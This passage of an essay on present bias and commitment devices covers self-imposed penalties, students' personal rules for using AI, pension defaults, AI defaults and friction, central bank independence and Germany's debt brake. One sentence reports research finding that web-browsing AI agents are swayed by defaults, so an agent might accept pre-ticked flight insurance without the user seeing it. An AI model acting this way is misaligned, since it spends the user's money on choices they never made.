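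John suspects that many clients chose penalties that were too small. Suppose that writing an essay unaided takes effort worth 10 today and builds skill worth 12 later. A student with a β of 0.75 values that skill at only 9 on the day, so only an immediate penalty of more than 1 will stop them from using AI. If they wrongly expect a β of 0.8, they predict that they will value the skill at 9.6 and that a penalty of 0.5 will be enough. On the day, 9 plus 0.5 is still less than 10, so they use AI, pay the penalty and don't gain the skill. A completely naive student would also have failed to gain the skill, but would not have agreed to a penalty in the first place.

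John's results fit this explanation. Among people with similar present bias, those who were more aware of it were less likely to open an account. When they did open one, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. Her review of other trials shows that people often fail to keep such commitments. Only 20 per cent of people who bet on losing weight won, although 63 per cent of those who staked money on regular gym visits kept their pledge. A failed commitment can still help, since some of the smokers who lost their deposits said they had at least spent less on cigarettes.

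Self-imposed deadlines can also fail to help. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, paid students to put long lists of words in alphabetical order within a week or two. Many students set themselves earlier, binding deadlines, but this did not increase the share of tasks they completed. They often started close to the deadline, made a mistake and had no time to correct it. Present-biased students with three tasks did about as well as everyone else, even without extra deadlines. They seem to have underestimated their own self-control, and the earlier deadlines only gave them less time.

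Some people also accept commitment contracts with opposite aims. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts to go to the gym more often and contracts to go less often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less. Some may have misunderstood the offer or wanted to please the researchers. This makes wanting a commitment device a less reliable sign of present bias.

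The gym contracts increased exercise, but Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering them left people worse off on balance, and that a small payment for each visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently. When the researchers made people more aware of their time inconsistency, fewer wanted a contract. The simplest theory predicts the opposite, but John's explanation predicts a fall in demand if people realise that the contract is too weak to work.

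Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, and that those who used them also showed other signs of wanting to cut down. This is a good defence of the phone limits, but it doesn't apply to contracts that people sign once and then forget.

### Students who wrote rules for using AI

None of these trials offered people a binding limit on their own use of AI. The closest evidence comes from contracts that nobody enforced. *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (Padiyath, Shen and Ericson, 2026) describes 217 students in a Python programming course in autumn 2025. The course allowed AI as long as students disclosed it. In the second week, students wrote down what they wanted to learn and set their own rules for when they would or would not use AI. They revisited their rules after each of two exams, in weeks 5 and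 11. The exercise counted for 1.5 per cent of the grade, whatever they wrote.

Some students decided to work on a problem alone for 30 or 40 minutes before asking AI. Others planned to use it only when no teacher was available, or to word their requests so that it helped without giving the answer. Of the 185 who completed the last reflection, 108 (58 per cent) said the contract had changed how they thought about using AI. Many of them had never considered when or why they used it. Another 46 said they already knew how they wanted to use it, so the contract changed little. Some of these 46 used AI carefully, but one would rather get the points without understanding the work than get neither.

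Of the 185 students, 23 forgot about the contract between reflections, and 21 valued their rules but abandoned them under pressure. Padiyath and colleagues point out that keeping the rules required self-control in hundreds of separate decisions, whereas using AI freely required none.

These results probably overstate how well the contract worked. There was no comparison group, the students knew their teachers would read their answers, and a change in thinking may not change behavior. Of the 211 students who wrote rules, 26 never completed the last reflection. At most a quarter of those who completed it had forgotten or abandoned their rules, but if all the missing students had too, the share of all 211 could be as high as a third.

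The students who forgot may have needed only a reminder, and several asked for weekly check-ins. Those who abandoned rules they still valued fit present bias better, because they made a plan in advance and dropped it when the work was due. But the self-control problem may have come earlier. One student admitted to using AI after starting an assignment "way too last minute". By then, even a perfectly patient person might have seen no other way to finish on time. For this student, splitting the assignment into parts with separate deadlines might help more than a rule about AI, as long as the deadlines left time to correct mistakes.

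A lock would replace those hundreds of decisions with one, and a student in the course suggested a similar "screen limit" for AI. We don't know how many others would accept it. People in Yan's experiment rarely placed any restriction on a simulated assistant, although they would have lost nothing by doing so. The chess study didn't test this, but researchers could offer some programming students a lock on AI and others a contract that penalised them for using it too little. If nearly as many accepted the contract, demand for the lock would be very weak evidence that students wanted to limit their use of AI.

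### Who would use a limit on AI

The people who sign up are not always those who need the most help. In the smoking trial, 74 per cent of those who signed had said they would quit within six months, compared with 48 per cent of those who refused. Those who signed were also less likely to smell of cigarettes, and no more likely to say they were so addicted that they needed help. More of them had tried to avoid situations that made them want to smoke, so some were already managing their temptation. In a 2023 draft of their study, Aksoy and colleagues report that impatient students were less likely to use Pocket Points, and that students who said their phones distracted them were no more likely to use it than anyone else.

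Other trials did better at reaching people with self-control problems. Women whose survey answers showed present bias were more likely to open the Green Bank's locked account, though there was no clear effect among men. Less conscientious students were more likely to set themselves binding deadlines. The phone limits helped people most if they wanted to cut down and scored high on a measure of phone addiction. A free limit that takes a minute to set therefore seems able to reach heavy users, as long as they already want to change.

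With AI, this would include a student who knows that taking answers harms their learning, as the chess students apparently did. It might also include new users. Padiyath and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that "if this happens, I will do that" plans work better for starting new behaviour than for changing strong habits. Someone who has had a chatbot write every difficult email for two years would probably find a written rule less useful than someone who has just started.

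People who don't notice what they are losing, or who feel sure they can stop whenever they like, are unlikely to adopt a voluntary limit. Such a limit would also do little for an employee whose deadline assumes that AI will do half the work, because the employee might gladly accept it and then have to remove it to keep the job.

Organisations can restrict people who would never restrict themselves. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, argues that naive people may join such an organisation if they judge it by how well earlier members have done. A student who sees no need to block their own access to a chatbot might choose a course because its graduates get good jobs, even though it bans AI from its workshops. Students can judge a course this way only once it has a record, and the effects of learning with or without AI may take years to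 show.

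## Pension savers enrolled automatically

An organisation can also change what people do without restricting them, by changing what happens if they do nothing. Until April 1998, employees of a large American health care and insurance company had to fill in a form or phone to join its pension plan, and choose how much to save and which of nine funds to put it in. From that month, the company enrolled every new employee unless they declined. It set their contribution at 3 per cent of pay and put all of it in a money market fund, a very cautious investment. They could change the rate or the fund at any time.

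*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000) compared people hired in the year before a company introduced automatic enrolment with people hired in the year after, when both groups had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Of those who had to sign up, 37 per cent were in the plan, compared with 86 per cent of those enrolled automatically. Both groups had the same investment choices and employer contributions. The company had also dropped a one-year waiting period, but that seems to have made almost no difference.

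The default, the option that applies when a person makes no choice, also strongly affected how much people saved. About 61 per cent of the new employees kept both the 3 per cent rate and the money market fund, a combination that only 1 per cent of earlier employees had. Among people in the plan, the average contribution fell from 7.4 to 4.4 per cent of pay. But average saving across all employees, counting those outside the plan as saving nothing, rose from about 2.7 to 3.8 per cent.

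Some people therefore saved less than they otherwise would have. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 per cent of the new employees were contributing 3 per cent but would have joined at a different rate without automatic enrolment, and most people who chose their own rate chose 6 per cent or more. Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes a warning from the published version of their paper that automatic enrolment might lower total saving after a few years.

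### Why people stay where they start

Present bias can keep savers at the default by making them delay. Working out the right rate and fund takes effort now, and the benefit comes only later. A naive person can therefore keep the default for years while always expecting to change it soon, like someone who keeps meaning to take a task back from an AI system. The same delay keeps people out of a plan they have to join themselves, and keeps them at the default 3 per cent contribution rate in a plan that enrols them automatically.

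Real employees were less likely to stay with the defaults than this. Among those in the plan after automatic enrolment, the share at the default contribution rate and fund fell from 92 per cent at first to 57 per cent after 15 months. Some people may have learned more about investing, or had a free afternoon when the effort of switching seemed smaller.

Madrian and Shea doubt that people stayed in the plan only because they kept putting off leaving it. Declining was simple, nearly everyone who declined did so in the first month, and participation then stayed at around 85 per cent. But procrastination would also produce a steady rate, because a naive person who faces the same effort every week either acts at once or never acts. Participation among people who had to sign up is better evidence. It rose with length of service, so many of those who had not yet joined apparently wanted to but were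 slow to do it.

People can also take a default as advice. Some employees hired before the change were never enrolled automatically but chose to join after it. They were much more likely to use the money market fund than colleagues who had joined earlier. Delay can't explain this, because they had already made the effort to choose a fund. They seem to have assumed that the company recommended its default.

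Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, tends to make people keep what they already have. Someone outside the plan sees joining as a loss of take-home pay, while someone already in it sees leaving as a loss of retirement savings. The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. Participation was higher among automatically enrolled employees than even among people who had worked at the company for many years, so automatic enrolment probably did more than speed up a decision that everyone would have reached.

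Keeping a default pension choice doesn't prove that an employee has present bias. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by the economist Choukhmane in which the trouble of changing a pension choice is equivalent to losing $250. New employees often leave soon and may lose their employer's contributions when they do, so they have little reason to make a change early on, whichever default they start with.

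### Agreeing now to save later

Automatic enrolment gets people saving, but often at a low rate. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2001) proposes a plan to raise that rate. Employees agree in advance to contribute more each time their pay rises. Each increase takes only part of the pay rise, so their take-home pay doesn't fall. The increases continue up to a set limit unless the employee opts out.

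The plan uses present bias to help people save more. Suppose saving more means giving up spending worth 10 now for a benefit worth 12 in retirement. Someone with a β of 0.75 values that benefit at only 9, so they refuse to start now. If the increase starts next year, both the spending and the benefit lie in the future, so β reduces them to 7.5 and 9, and the person agrees. As *Behavioral Economics and the Retirement Savings Crisis* puts it, "Self-control is easier to accept if delayed rather than immediate." When the increase arrives, they would again prefer the spending, but only by 1. If the effort of opting out outweighs that difference, they stay in the plan.

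Benartzi and Thaler (2013) report that 78 per cent of the employees offered the plan at the first company to try it joined. Those who joined raised their saving from 3.5 to 13.6 per cent of pay in under four years. A far larger share of people joined than signed up for most of the voluntary commitment devices, perhaps because employees give up nothing when they join and can leave later. But those who joined had chosen to save more, and some would presumably have raised their contributions anyway.

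Many employers have since made the yearly increases automatic for everyone who does not opt out. An early study found that about 85 per cent of employees accepted them, but most of its records ended before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues looked at what happened when the increases came due in 21 pension plans, and found that 43 per cent of employees accepted the first, 36 per cent the second and 29 per cent the third. Acceptance was higher, at around 60 per cent, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because the employees in their own sample were more aware of each increase as it approached, which would mean that the default works partly because people don't notice it.

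### How much of the effect lasts

Choi and colleagues also measured how much extra money automatic policies leave in people's accounts. They studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011, and compared about 62,000 people hired in the year after each change with about 56,000 hired in the year before. They first assumed, as early research suggested, that the first year's pattern would continue and that 85 per cent of people would accept the increases, and estimated that the policies raised saving by 2.6 per cent of income. When they followed what people actually did, the estimate fell by 77 per cent, to 0.6 per cent of income.

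Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6 per cent of income, automatic increases alone added 0.2 per cent, and firms that introduced both gained 0.8 per cent. Several things wore the effect down:

- People who had to sign up gradually did so, and raised their own contributions faster than people enrolled automatically.
- More than half of employees opted out of the increases.
- Many left the firm before they had earned the right to keep all of their employer's contributions.
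- When people left, they took out 42 per cent of the money in their accounts as cash.

The withdrawals are most relevant to present bias. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which present bias makes a savings default work but also leads people to spend the savings once they change jobs and can withdraw them. A default helps while saving takes no effort and spending does, but it doesn't make people more patient.

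The sample of nine firms is small, and the calculation assumes that people who leave will behave the same way at an identical firm. With Vanguard's higher acceptance rates, the two policies together would add 1.1 per cent of income instead of 0.8. *The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a statistics blog post, takes part of its title from an email reporting that "the crown jewel of the Nudge literature" had shrunk by three quarters. That is a fair description of the effect on long-run saving, but participation at Madrian and Shea's company did jump.

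Researchers also disagree about nudges in general, which change how a choice is presented without banning anything or altering the incentives much. Choi and colleagues report that DellaVigna and Linos found smaller effects in trials run by government nudge units than in published academic studies. Publication bias, journals' tendency to publish striking results, explained 60 to 70 per cent of the difference. However, DellaVigna and Linos excluded nudges that changed a default. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues analysed many default experiments and found a large average effect. Defaults therefore look stronger than reminders and redesigned letters. But publication bias could have inflated the results of the default experiments too, and the pension results show that a large effect on the first choice can lead to only a modest effect on the final outcome.

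### What a default could do for control over AI

Defaults reach people who would never sign up for a limit on themselves. Only 13 per cent of the pay group least likely to join the pension plan did so unprompted, but at least 80 per cent of every pay group took part when the company enrolled people automatically. A chatbot that gave hints unless students asked for the full answer would also affect students who saw no need for a limit. In the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues, most people who had such an assistant never asked for a full solution.

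The company that sets a default chooses what behaviour it encourages, and AI companies often gain when people delegate more. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how apps promote AI features, found some that were on by default and hard to remove. The exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's workouts with no way to turn them off. Other apps let people decline only "for the moment", so they would have to decline again later. Pension savers who were enrolled automatically, by contrast, had to opt out only once. Employers may also push people to delegate more. *Moving Laggards*, a trial registered for 2026 at one of Europe's largest banks, was designed to send thousands of employees emails encouraging them to use AI more.

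Companies can also set defaults that limit AI. Website owners can signal that AI developers may not train on their pages, and *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) estimates that between 15 and 78 per cent of these opt-outs came from a default set by the company providing the website's software or services. When such companies left the choice to owners, most owners did nothing. It is legally unclear whether such a default counts as the owner's decision. One alternative is to make people choose, as the internet company Cloudflare does when someone registers a new site. An AI assistant could likewise require new users to choose between finished answers and hints before they start. They couldn't put the decision off, and nobody would mistake the company's preference for advice. Everyone who got hints would have asked for them, though fewer people would get them than if hints were the default.

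### Experiments on AI that appears unasked

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran the closest test of an AI default in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them answer "I don't know". The AI advice, which was nearly always wrong, was available on request in one experiment and appeared automatically in the next.

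| | AI advice on request | AI advice shown automatically |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", without AI | 32% | 35% |
| "I don't know", with AI | 2% | 1% |
| Correct answers, with AI | 11% | 7% |

Changing the default made little difference, because people who had to ask for the advice asked for it on an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions. When they stood to win or lose 10 cents on each answer, they asked on 4.5, and the results of the two experiments were still similar: people with AI answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly when they had to ask and 14 per cent when they didn't. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so small differences mean little. The contrast with pensions makes sense, because a new employee has to spend an afternoon to leave the default, while someone who wants a chatbot's answer needs one click. Turning AI off by default may not hold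 people back for long if they can get it with a single click.

A default may also affect some people much more than others, because people differ widely in how much they delegate. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website, such as deleting a post or adding a user. One group had no AI assistant, another could choose whether to use one, and the third was told to rely on it as much as possible. Among students with the assistant, about half the variation in how much they used it came from differences between students. They did not seem to avoid delegating risky tasks like deletion. The assistant saved them clicks and scrolling but no significant amount of time. The experiment varied what students were told, not the setting they started with, so it doesn't show what effect a true default would have had.

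Search engines have changed a default for far more people by placing an AI summary above the results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users were more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary, and very rarely clicked on the summary's sources. They may have been satisfied with the summary without checking it. Google may also show summaries mostly for simple questions, which people would have stopped researching sooner anyway.

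If one click is too easy, a protective default could add a short delay before people can use the AI. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested several obstacles, including one that locked people out for a time. These led some participants to rely less on the chatbot's answers. "I just wrote it myself," one of them said. In the earlier model of present bias, a delay should work better than its length suggests, because it moves the chatbot's help into the future, where β shrinks its value. But a wait of a few seconds may still count as the present, and an annoyed user can switch to a chatbot without a delay.

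A default that only asks for permission is even weaker. In Yan's experiment, 148 unwanted actions went through under the rules that people had set for their assistant. People approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because the rules allowed them. Making "never" the default for the riskiest actions might have stopped more of them, but this was not tested.

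The pension results also suggest that a protective setting should follow people from one product to the next. Choi and colleagues propose automatically carrying a worker's savings rate over to their next job, because otherwise each new employer starts them at the lowest rate again. Someone who has set one chatbot to give hints faces the same problem whenever they try another, and people change chatbots much more easily than jobs.

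A company could test why people keep an AI default by randomly assigning new users of a writing assistant to start with full drafts, suggestions only, or a required choice between the two. It could tell some users that their setting was picked at random, which would remove any implied advice. It could also ask everyone which setting they would want in a month, then check which one they were using when the month was up. If people who had wanted suggestions were still getting full drafts, and kept saying they would switch soon, procrastination would be the likely reason. Anthropic's change of default in Claude Code can't show why people keep a default, because it applied to most new sessions at once.

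Defaults also affect people who hand their choices to AI agents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate websites for their users, and found that defaults swayed them in the same direction as people. Agents that reasoned more before acting were much less susceptible to defaults, but more susceptible to information about what others had chosen. An agent that books a flight might therefore accept insurance that the airline has already ticked, without the user ever seeing the box.

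## Central banks and debt limits

A default does little to restrain a government, because the government can change it by passing another law. Governments have tried two ways to make such changes harder. One is to give a decision to an independent body, such as a central bank that sets interest rates without the finance minister's permission. The other is to write a numerical limit, such as a ceiling on borrowing, into law or the constitution.

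### Breaking a promise without present bias

Economists usually justify independent central banks with an argument from the 1970s. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do what is best for its citizens at every moment and still leave them worse off than if it had tied its own hands. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. Once houses stand there, the government has good reason to protect them with dams. It can announce beforehand that it will never build dams, but people know it will give in, so they build houses there anyway.

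Inflation can work in the same way. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, according to the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which hire more people. In the textbook version, which Macmillan's *Time Inconsistency and the Tradeoff Between Inflation and Unemployment* sets out, unemployment is

$$u = u_n - \alpha(\pi - \pi^e)$$

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, uₙ is the unemployment rate when there is no surprise, and α is how far a surprise of one percentage point reduces unemployment.

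Suppose that uₙ is 5 per cent, α is 0.5, and people dislike inflation of π per cent as much as π²/16 percentage points of extra unemployment. Inflation of 4 per cent is then as bad as one extra percentage point of unemployment. The government wants to minimise the total harm from inflation and unemployment.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government causes | Unemployment | Harm from inflation | Total harm |
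|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 0 | 5 |
| 0% | 4% | 3% | 1 | 4 |
| 4% | 4% | 5% | 1 | 6 |
| 4% | 0% | 7% | 0 | 7 |

The government promises zero inflation. If people believe the promise and the government keeps it, the total harm is 5. But once wages are fixed, causing 4 per cent inflation would reduce the harm to 4, so the government is tempted to break the promise. People foresee this, so they expect 4 per cent from the start and set wages to match. Because the inflation is expected, unemployment stays at 5 per cent and the harm is 6. Suddenly keeping the promise wouldn't help, because with wages set for 4 per cent inflation, zero inflation would raise the harm to 7.

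Nobody in this example has present bias. Unemployment and inflation arrive together, so there is no later harm for β to discount, and Kydland and Prescott say the problem is "not due to myopia". The problem doesn't require disagreement either, unlike the inconsistency of the legislatures that Jackson and Yariv studied. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even if every household has the same tastes. The plan fails because other people act on their expectations before the government acts.

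Present bias could still make things worse. Suppose a government that breaks its promise once gains 1 now but loses people's trust for two years, and suffers a harm of 6 instead of 5 in each. The later loss totals 2, so a patient government keeps its word. A government would break it only if its β were below 0.5. Few people have a β that low, but a government that expects to lose the next election may act as if it did.

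### Appointing someone stricter

*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed a remedy, which is to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who thinks inflation is twice as harmful as the public does would choose 2 per cent inflation. People would expect 2 per cent, unemployment would stay at 5 per cent, and the harm by the public's own standards would fall from 6 to 5.25. A banker who thinks inflation is four times as harmful would choose 1 per cent, and the harm would be about 5.06.

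Rogoff concludes that the ideal banker is much stricter about inflation than the public but still cares about jobs. The strictest possible banker seems best in the example only because the example has no shocks. When the price of oil jumps, a banker who cares only about inflation will let unemployment rise as far as it takes to keep prices steady.

Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* suggests giving an ordinary banker a lower inflation target instead. If temptation adds 4 percentage points to whatever inflation rate the banker aims for, the government should set the target 4 points below the rate it wants. In the model, this removes the extra inflation without making unemployment swing more, as long as one year's unemployment doesn't carry over into the next. The target would be awkward to defend in public because everyone would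 know the bank was going to miss it.

Both remedies assume that the government will not interfere with the banker. Once people have set wages for 2 per cent inflation, the government in the example would still prefer 4 per cent, because that would reduce the harm from 5.25 to 5. If it can dismiss the banker, it will be tempted to. The economist Bennett McCallum made this objection in 1995. He argued that delegation moves the temptation, because the government must now resist interfering with the bank instead of resisting inflation. He also doubted that the original temptation was so strong, because a central banker who understands the argument can see that surprise inflation gains nothing on average and can choose not to create it.

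### Does independence lower inflation?

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, compared 16 rich countries and found that those where politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation. They found little sign that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to have almost no economic downside, and governments adopted it quickly. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, none of 72 countries had a strongly independent central bank in the 1980s, but 28 of 96 did by 2003.

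A country whose voters hate inflation may elect careful governments and also set up an independent central bank, which would then get credit for what the voters did. The US Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* objects that studies linking independence to low inflation may have found only the proximate cause. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that the ultimate cause was political support, above all from banks and other financial firms, which lose money when prices rise. In his account, inflation stayed low where these firms had enough influence to protect the central bank, and legal independence achieved little where they didn't.

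Later studies have tried to address this by following countries before and after they changed the law. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that independence reduced inflation mostly in countries with moderate checks on their politicians. Where the checks were weak, politicians could ignore the new law, and where they were strong, policy was already fairly good. They also found signs that governments began to spend more after losing control of monetary policy, so that the same pressure shifted to fiscal policy.

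These comparisons don't fully solve the problem, because a country may reform its central bank in the same year that its voters lose patience with inflation. Thomas Drechsel studied political pressure directly, using records of US presidents' meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials to identify times of unusual pressure, such as Richard Nixon's first term. Prices rose afterwards, with little benefit to output. In 2010, Klomp and de Haan pooled the studies of independence and found that journals had favoured striking results, but that independence still had an effect on inflation after they corrected for this. Independence probably lowers inflation, but only where something besides the law protects it.

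### The fight over the Federal Reserve

In the United States, President Donald Trump has been testing that protection. He has long demanded lower interest rates. On 25 August 2025 he told Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, that he was removing her. He cited an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before she took office. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can dismiss them early only "for cause". Cook sued, and the courts let her keep working while the case proceeded.

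On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Cook by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority upheld governors' protection from dismissal without cause and held that a president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer before dismissing her. The Court did not decide whether the allegation against Cook was sufficient cause. In a separate case on the same day, it ruled that the president can dismiss the heads of other agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, at will. The majority made an exception for the Federal Reserve largely because the founders had kept its predecessor, the First Bank of the United States, out of political hands, and a new regulator, including one for AI, would have no such predecessor.

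The ruling also set out how the White House could try again. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that Trump set up the committee in October and planned a hearing for early November. Its three members are his chief economic adviser and two other officials he chose. On 17 November, Cook's lawyers said she would not take part in the hearing, by then scheduled for December, and called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She was still in office at that point, nearly 15 months after Trump first tried to dismiss her.

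Trump chose the Federal Reserve's new chairman, Kevin Warsh, who took over in late May 2026. Trump said at the time that he would not have picked Warsh without expecting lower rates. *Trump says he will defer to Warsh on rate hike* (Halaschak, 2026) reports that in July Trump still wanted a cut but said he would defer to Warsh. In September the Federal Reserve instead raised rates shortly before the congressional elections of 3 November, which a central bank under the president's control would have been very unlikely to do.

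In October the Fed left rates between 3.75 and 4 per cent. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) reports that Cook was one of two members who voted to raise them again, so the committee would lose one of its firmest votes against inflation if she were removed. Trump has called Warsh's colleagues "hostile" and "partisan" but has not attacked Warsh. Reuters attributes Warsh's hard line to persistent inflation and market doubts about his independence. If so, the suspicion that Trump had chosen a pliable chairman helped make Warsh strict. Investors who expect a central bank to tolerate inflation can demand higher interest the same day, without waiting for a court.

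Independence has not kept prices stable. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), Warsh concedes that inflation has been above the 2 per cent goal for close to six years. Political pressure need not be the cause, since energy prices have also risen and central bankers can misjudge the economy even without political pressure. But years of missing its target give people less reason to defend the bank when a president attacks it, and Posen argues that the bank depends on this support.

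### Germany's debt brake

A numerical limit in a constitution leaves less to anyone's judgement. Germany added one, known as the debt brake, to its Basic Law in 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up its debt. It limited the federal government's deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP a year, after allowing for the effects of booms and slumps, and barred the 16 states from running any such deficit. Changing it requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament.

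The federal limit applied in full only from 2016, and the states' limit from 2020. A parliament with present bias would choose a delay like this, for the same reason that Thaler and Benartzi's savers agreed in advance to higher contributions. But the delay also gave governments time to adjust without sudden cuts during a recession, which a perfectly patient parliament would have wanted too.

For a decade the debt brake seemed to work. Public debt fell from about 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019. Low interest rates and steady growth caused much of the fall, so the limit was seldom painful. Critics complained that the government was saving money by letting bridges and railways decay.

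The rule has an escape clause for natural disasters and unusual emergencies beyond the state's control. A majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower chamber, can then vote to exceed the limit if they also adopt a plan to repay the money. They did so for 2020, 2021 and 2022, because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

In early 2022, Germany's new coalition found that €60 billion of the borrowing approved for the pandemic had not been needed. It transferred that borrowing authority to a climate fund for use in later years. Members of the opposition Christian Democrats challenged the transfer in the Federal Constitutional Court, which struck it down on 15 November 2023. The judges held that the government had not shown how the climate spending was connected to the pandemic, that it could not save emergency borrowing for later years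 without an emergency, and that parliament had changed the 2021 budget too late, after the year had ended.

Unlike Anthropic, which decided for itself whether its escape clause applied, the German government had to satisfy a court. As a result of the ruling, the government declared an emergency for 2023 after most of the year had passed, ended some subsidies early, and then quarrelled over the next budget until the coalition collapsed in November 2024.

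The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks they agreed with the Social Democrats to loosen it. In March, parliament exempted defence and related spending above 1 per cent of GDP, created a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection over 12 years, and allowed the states a small deficit. The outgoing Bundestag passed the amendment before the newly elected one met. Two parties likely to oppose it held just over a third of the seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block it.

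Keeping a promise until the election and breaking it when the money is needed resembles present bias. But the parties had new information about defence, because the American government had cast doubt on its support for Ukraine and Europe in the weeks between the vote and the deal. The infrastructure fund is harder to explain by new information, since the bridges had been crumbling for years and the Christian Democrats knew this during the campaign. They may have thought all along that the limit was too tight and judged it unwise to tell voters so. In that case, they misled voters without changing their own minds.

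Borrowing soon rose. In its 2026 budget, the federal government planned about €98 billion of new debt, or more than €180 billion including the special funds. The infrastructure fund was meant to pay for additional investment, but in November 2025 the German Council of Economic Experts, which advises the government, warned that much of the money was replacing spending from the ordinary budget. Moving a railway project into the fund, for example, leaves more in the ordinary budget for pensions or tax cuts. The coalition also appointed a commission to propose a more lasting reform of the rule.

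### Do debt limits work?

Many countries and regions have some kind of debt limit, so researchers can compare them. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) analyses this research as a whole. An earlier version covers 30 studies published over about a decade. Taken at face value, the studies show that fiscal rules restrain deficits.

The effect is much less certain once researchers allow for governments' own preferences. Thrifty voters elect thrifty governments, which run small deficits and are also more willing to adopt a debt limit, so a simple comparison overstates the limit's effect. Studies that try to correct for this find weaker effects. Heinemann and colleagues also found signs of publication bias. Accounting for either problem is enough to make the effect statistically insignificant by the usual standard.

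Limits may still have a moderate effect that the better methods missed, since those methods also give less precise estimates. Limits seem to have more effect in countries with independent bodies to monitor the budget and formal procedures for dealing with a breach. The European Union's limits were weak in this respect, because the finance ministers who had to enforce them also had to obey them. In November 2003, when France and Germany had both exceeded the deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP, the ministers voted to suspend the proceedings against the two countries.

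The research on central banks had the same flaw, since countries that dislike inflation choose independent banks, but the effect of independence held up better after correction. One possible reason is that a central bank controls interest rates directly, while a debt limit applies to the total of hundreds of separate decisions, some of which a government can move off the books.

### How much freedom to leave

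A limit without exceptions sometimes does more harm than the overspending it prevents. Suppose a government can spend money each year at a later cost of 12. The spending is worth 10 in a normal year and 20 in an emergency. A government with a β of 0.75 values the later cost at 9, so it spends every year and loses 2 in each normal one. A complete ban avoids those losses but gives up a gain of 8 in every emergency, so it is better only if emergencies occur in fewer than one year in five.

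An escape clause would provide both commitment and flexibility if somebody could tell a real emergency from an invented one. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the harder case in which only the government knows how much it needs to spend. It can't prove that it needs to spend more this year, and it would claim to need more in any year if a claim were enough to permit the spending.

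Suppose that the right amount to spend varies between 40 and 60, with every amount in between equally likely, and that a government with present bias always spends 5 too much. A fixed budget of 50 stops the overspending but can be wrong by as much as 10. A ceiling of 60 does no harm, because the right amount is never higher. A ceiling of 55 is better. When the right amount is between 50 and 60, the government spends 55, which is right on average and never wrong by more than 5. When the right amount is below 50, the government overspends by 5 as before. If harm equals the square of the error, the average harm is about 33 with the fixed budget, 25 with no limit and 17 with the ceiling of 55.

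Amador and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how often needs of different sizes occur, a simple ceiling works at least as well as any more complex scheme, including one that lets the government overspend if it accepts a penalty. The government can choose freely up to the ceiling but cannot go past it. This is some defence of debt limits against the charge that they are crude. Even with the limit, though, the government in the example still overspends in ordinary years.

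The proof doesn't show how high to set the ceiling. It should be higher if present bias is weaker or the range of possible needs is wider. Germany set its limit at 0.35 per cent of GDP in 2009, when few politicians expected a pandemic or a war in Europe. If the right amount to spend in some year turns out to be 150, a ceiling of 55 is far worse than no limit, and the country needs either an escape clause that outsiders can police or a way to change the ceiling.

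### Whose hands are tied?

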